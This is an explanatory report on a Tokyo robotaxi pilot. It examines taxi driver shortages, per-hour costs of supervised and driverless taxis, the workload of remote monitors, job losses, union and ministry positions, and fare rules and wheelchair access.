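The pilot won't relieve a shortage of drivers at first, because every car will still have a driver. A later driverless service could save a lot of labour, but only if one person can monitor several cars remotely. Hinomaru Kotsu's president cites driver shortages as a reason for taking part, but that argument is much stronger for Japan as a whole than for central Tokyo, where the number of drivers has been recovering since 2023.

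### Is Tokyo short of drivers?

Japan was losing taxi drivers long before the pandemic. Taxi companies had 381,943 drivers at the end of fiscal 2004 and 261,671 in March 2020, according to the transport ministry. Demand was also falling for much of that time, so the decline doesn't by itself show a shortage. Another 47,000 drivers then left in three years because of the pandemic.

| Company taxi drivers | Japan | Tokyo |
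|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 261,671 | 70,679 |
| March 2023 | 214,972 | 61,069 |
| March 2025 | 224,428 | 64,524 |
| March 2026 | No figure found | 66,733 |
| March 2025 compared with March 2020 | 86% | 91% |

The later national figures come from the national taxi federation, and the Tokyo figures come from the Tokyo taxi association's 2026 yearbook. By March 2026, the number of registered drivers in Tokyo was back to 94 percent of its earlier level. Some of these drivers have probably stopped driving, so the trend is more informative than the total. In December 2025, only 54,663 of 66,746 registered company drivers held a current driver card, according to the Tokyo Taxi Center's *センターニュース No.661* (2026).

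Conditions are worse in the north. According to ministry figures, Hokkaido and four prefectures of northern Honshu had 76 to 82 percent as many drivers in July 2024 as in March 2020, and the average ages there ranged from 62 to 67. Tokyo's company drivers average 55.6, against 63.3 nationally, according to the ministry's January 2026 slides on Tokyo fares. The federation gives a national average of 56.8 from a government wage survey, so the age gap may be smaller. Tokyo's owner-drivers are a clearer problem, because they average 63.9 and their number has fallen by a quarter since March 2020, to 8,584.

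Low pay helps explain why companies struggle to recruit. Taxi drivers across Japan earned an estimated 4.51 million yen in 2025, compared with 5.54 million in manufacturing. However, drivers in their early twenties earned 4.83 million yen, about 1.2 million more than factory workers of the same age, and drivers over 65 earned slightly more than factory workers in their age group. In Tokyo, drivers earn 1.42 million yen a year less than the average for all industries and work about 40 more hours a month, according to the Tokyo taxi association's *おかげさまで114年目 タクシーは「進化」し続けます！* (2026).

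Booking apps provide the best evidence on whether passengers can get a taxi. Officials use app data to estimate how many more taxis are needed at certain hours, then let taxi companies meet that need with private cars and part-time drivers.

| Time | App data, March 2024 | App data, February 2026 | With the Tokyo association's additions, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 7–11 a.m. | 1,780 cars | 870 cars | 2,080 cars |
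| Friday and Saturday, 4–8 p.m. | 1,100 cars | None listed | 550 cars |
| Saturday, midnight–5 a.m. | 2,540 cars | None listed | 1,020 cars |
| Sunday, 10 a.m.–2 p.m. | 270 cars | None listed | 135 cars |

The association's additions should be treated with some caution, because its members run the private-car scheme. Two of the totals are exactly half the 2024 figures, which suggests a rule of thumb rather than a fresh count. The app data alone show that central Tokyo was short of 870 cars on weekday mornings, about 5 percent of the roughly 17,500 company taxis that operate on an average day. The ministry found that apps matched passengers with cars more successfully in 2025 than in 2023 in about 90 percent of time slots.

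Central Tokyo's company taxis carried 17 percent fewer passengers in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2019, although the number of drivers had fallen by only 6 percent. Some of the lost passengers may have given up looking for a taxi, but these figures aren't evidence of a severe general shortage. Tokyo mainly needs more taxis on weekday mornings.

Japan has quicker remedies for that than robotaxis. The ministry credits the 2022 fare rise with attracting 4,473 more drivers by October 2025, though the recovery from the pandemic and easier entry probably helped too. Japan abolished the geography test for taxi drivers in February 2024 and later cut the minimum training for a taxi licence from six days to three. Companies are also moving some shifts from late night to the morning. The case for robotaxis is stronger in the long run, as older drivers retire and Japan's working population shrinks.

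### What an hour of taxi service costs

A robotaxi with a safety operator needs as much labour as an ordinary taxi. If the pilot had 15 cars and each ran for 5,000 hours a year, Hinomaru Kotsu would need about 34 full-time drivers to staff them. Those drivers would still carry passengers, but would no longer be available for its ordinary taxis.

This example compares the cost of one hour of service by an ordinary taxi, a supervised robotaxi and a driverless one. The wages come from official and industry figures, while the working hours and automated equipment costs are assumptions.

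- **Driver: 2,360 yen.** This is the national average pay of 4.51 million yen plus 690,000 yen in employer's social insurance (the Tokyo association's figure), divided by an assumed 2,200 hours a year.
- **Remote monitor: 3,600 yen.** No wage for this job is available, so the example uses the 2025 average for all Tokyo workers, 459,078 yen a month, from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government. It adds the same insurance and assumes 1,720 hours a year, because taxi drivers work about 40 hours a month more than average.
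- **Ordinary car, energy, depot and overheads: 1,010 yen.** The ministry puts labour at about 70 percent of a taxi company's costs, which implies this amount for everything else.
- **Automated equipment: 400 yen.** Sensors and computers add an assumed 10 million yen to the price of the car, spread over five years of 5,000 hours each.
- **Software and data connection: 200 yen**, assumed.
- **Cleaning and roadside help: 300 yen**, assumed, for the extra work that a driver would otherwise do.

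| Yen per hour | Ordinary taxi | Supervised robotaxi | Driverless, 10 cars per monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or monitor | 2,360 | 2,360 | 360 |
| Ordinary running costs | 1,010 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| Automated equipment | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Software and connection | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Cleaning and roadside help | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| **Total** | **3,370** | **3,970** | **2,270** |

The ordinary taxi in the example costs about 16.9 million yen a year. Central Tokyo's taxis each took in about 15.9 million yen in fiscal 2025, so the example's cost is roughly realistic.

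The supervised robotaxi costs 18 percent more than the taxi. The driverless car costs a third less, but this depends on how many cars each monitor watches (N) and how much the equipment adds to the car's price (P, in yen). It is cheaper than an ordinary taxi when:

3,600/N + P/25,000 + 500 < 2,360

The left side is the cost of the monitor and the equipment plus the 500 yen for software, cleaning and help, to be compared with the cost of the driver they replace on the right.

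| Cars per monitor | Driverless cost per hour if P is 10 million yen | Highest P at which it matches an ordinary taxi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,510 yen | None; it always costs more |
| 2 | 3,710 yen | 1.5 million yen |
| 3 | 3,110 yen | 16.5 million yen |
| 5 | 2,630 yen | 28.5 million yen |
| 10 | 2,270 yen | 37.5 million yen |
| 30 | 2,030 yen | 43.5 million yen |

If the equipment costs 10 million yen, a driverless car becomes cheaper than one with a driver once each monitor oversees three cars, or six if the equipment costs 30 million yen. Most of the saving comes from the first 10 cars per monitor, and going from 10 to 30 saves only another 240 yen an hour. Beyond 10, a company would gain more from cheaper equipment or busier cars.

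The example probably understates the saving in Tokyo, where taxis take in about 60 percent more per day than in Nagoya and drivers are likely to earn more than the national average. But it leaves out profits for Uber and Wayve, and a robotaxi may work fewer hours than the example assumes. If the car worked only 2,500 hours a year, its equipment would cost 800 yen an hour instead of 400.

The Digital Society Promotion Council acknowledges that automated driving in Japan still costs more than human driving, and many of the 13 regions it chose for early services depend on subsidies. In *2040デジタル・モビリティ国家を自動運転で実現する提言* (2026), a government team led by the vice-minister for digital affairs set a target of making automated public transport cheaper than human-driven services, measured for instance by cost per kilometre.

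### How many cars can one person watch?

The government hopes one person can watch dozens of cars. That depends mainly on how often the cars need help and how long each problem takes to resolve. Suppose each car needs a monitor's help once every two hours, for three minutes. Ten cars would take up 15 minutes of the monitor's time each hour, so the monitor would already be busy about a quarter of the time when another car needed help. With 30 cars, the monitor would be busy about three-quarters of the time.

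A short delay is acceptable when a car is waiting at the kerb, but not when it is blocking an ambulance. Companies can reduce the risk of delays by pooling monitors, so that any free monitor takes the next call. Ten monitors sharing 300 cars would leave far fewer cars waiting than ten monitors with 30 cars each.

Better driving software matters more, because it would save labour even after the driver had left the car. If each car needed help only once every eight hours, 30 cars would take up about 11 minutes of a monitor's hour. The partners could make the first estimate of this workload during the supervised phase by recording which interventions a remote monitor could have handled and how long each would have taken.

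### Which jobs would remain?

Waymo and its partners eventually expect to have 100 cars in Tokyo. If a fleet that size ran as ordinary taxis, with each car working 5,000 hours a year, it would need about 227 drivers. If it were driverless and each monitor watched 10 cars at a time, it would need about 29 monitors. The money for cleaning and roadside help would pay for another 29 workers if it were all spent on wages at a driver's rate, so about three-quarters of the jobs would disappear.

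That would still be a small change for Tokyo, because 227 drivers are about 0.3 percent of the registered total. Companies could absorb it by recruiting slightly fewer people. A fleet of several thousand cars would be harder to absorb, especially if it grew faster than drivers retired.

Mechanics, cleaners and charging staff would keep their work, and some would have more of it. Drivers now notice a dirty seat or a forgotten bag between trips, so a driverless fleet would need cameras or more frequent visits to the depot. The transport ministry expects existing operations managers to move into remote monitoring and dispatch. Some drivers could do the same, but the job takes different skills, such as following several screens and communicating clearly under pressure. A driver who chose taxi work for its independence may also not want an office job.

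The ministry also expects human-driven services to become more valuable in welfare and care. A driver can fold out a wheelchair ramp, help an older passenger to the door or look after a child travelling alone. Tokyo companies also take women in labour to hospital, with specially trained drivers and waterproof sheets, and few expectant parents are likely to choose a driverless car for that trip. Passengers used the companies' service for 21 to 26 percent of births in the central area between April and December 2024, according to the Tokyo association.

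Human drivers are also easier to redeploy in an emergency. After the aircraft accident at Haneda in January 2024, taxis from neighbouring prefectures came to pick up stranded passengers under an exception to the usual limits on where they may work. A driverless car with a permit for a few wards couldn't easily do the same.

### What companies, unions and officials want

Hinomaru Kotsu plans to run human-driven taxis and robotaxis side by side but hasn't explained how it would divide the trips. A sensible division might give robotaxis short, predictable trips on weekday mornings, when Tokyo is short of taxis, and leave care work and complicated pick-ups to human drivers. But if robotaxis took the easiest and most profitable trips, the remaining drivers could end up doing harder work for the same pay.

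At its October 2025 conference, the national taxi federation called for its members to take a leading role in robotaxis. It also promised to fight any law that would let ride-hailing companies use independent drivers without involving a taxi company. Both positions protect its members' place in the market.

Drivers have different interests from their employers. In its demands for the 2026 wage negotiations, the taxi workers' federation Zenjiko Roren called for higher pay, higher fares, public money where fares can't cover decent wages, and legal rules on the commissions that booking apps charge. In one of its slogans, the federation asked whether society could cope with losing taxi work. The slogan is poor evidence of its views on robotaxis, because the demands beneath it concerned pay and the survival of taxi services.

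In June 2026 the congress of GMB, a British union, called for laws to protect taxi and private hire drivers from job losses and lower earnings, as Fraser (2026) reported in *Driverless taxis could cost 300,000 drivers their jobs*. The figure of 300,000 is a warning about possible future losses, not a measured effect.

Japan has a precedent for how extra taxis can affect drivers. After the government relaxed limits on entry and fleet sizes in 2002, the number of taxis grew by 7 percent, from about 208,000 to 222,500. Demand was falling, and the federation blames the resulting oversupply for worse working conditions and congestion. Drivers are vulnerable to oversupply because much of their pay usually depends on the fares they collect.

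The transport ministry recognises that driverless fleets could bring the same problem back. An owner whose car can run around the clock has a reason to keep it on the road even when demand is low. The ministry is therefore considering controls on fleet sizes and operating areas, and it wants trains and buses to remain the main way of moving large numbers of people in cities.

A literature review by the head of the ministry's policy institute (Yoneyama, 2026) supports that concern. It found that privately owned automated cars are likely to reduce the use of public transport and increase traffic, while shared rides that connect with trains and buses can make public transport more useful. A robotaxi with one passenger falls between these two cases. The review considers a future with widespread Level 4 driving, so it offers little evidence on how a small fleet would affect drivers' earnings.

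### Would passengers ride, and would they pay less?

Japanese passengers who have tried automated vehicles tend to like them, as Monet's survey on the Tokyo waterfront suggested. An automated bus in Sumoto, a hot-spring town in Hyogo, carried 900 people over 16 days. The ministry reports that 65 percent of the evening passengers surveyed had gone out because the bus was running.

These surveys covered people who had already chosen to ride, and the bus offered transport that the town otherwise lacked, so the results can't show how many Tokyo residents would accept a robotaxi when an ordinary taxi is two minutes away. The Tokyo association asks taxi passengers about fares, payment and shortages in an annual survey. Adding a question about robotaxis would cost little, and the answers from before and after the pilot would show whether the service had changed anyone's mind.

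**Fares** are unlikely to fall much at first, because the government sets minimum and maximum taxi fares in central Tokyo. Since 20 April 2026, the maximum for an ordinary car has been 500 yen for the first kilometre and 100 yen for each additional 232 metres. The minimum is 480 yen for the first kilometre and 100 yen for each additional 242 metres. An average trip of 4.6 kilometres costs between 1,980 and 2,100 yen, not counting waiting in traffic or pick-up charges.

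In the cost example, a driverless car was a third cheaper to run when each monitor oversaw 10 cars. If the company passed on the whole saving, the 2,100-yen trip would cost about 1,410 yen. The lowest standard fare allows a cut of only 6 percent, though companies can offer some discounts, such as coupons. This limit protects other drivers from a price war but also denies passengers much of the saving.

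The process for changing fares could delay cheaper trips further. Taxi companies normally start a fare revision by applying for one, and the ministry calculates the new fares from the costs of about 30 typical companies. A few robotaxis would barely affect that calculation, and their operators would have little reason to ask for lower fares.

About seven percentage points of the latest fare rise of 10.14 percent were for drivers' pay and working conditions, and ministers promised to monitor whether drivers received the money. A driverless service charging the same fares would collect that money without paying drivers. The ministry expects automation to bring cheaper fares eventually, along with subscriptions and prices that vary with demand, but it would have to change the current rules to allow most of this.

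Results from American cities would be only a partial guide to Tokyo, because ride-hailing prices in American cities can respond quickly to new competition. In Tokyo, the first effect on drivers would probably be fewer trips per shift.

**Access** could improve for some passengers and get worse for others. Driverless cars could serve quiet hours when few people want to work. But about 65 percent of Tokyo's taxis are now designed for a wide range of passengers, including wheelchair users, and the Leaf is not among the ministry's list of main certified models. Disabled passengers also get 10 percent off by showing a certificate or a phone app, so a driverless service would need another way to check that they qualify. If robotaxis replaced ordinary taxis before the companies solved these problems, the passengers who most depend on taxis could wait longer for one they can use.
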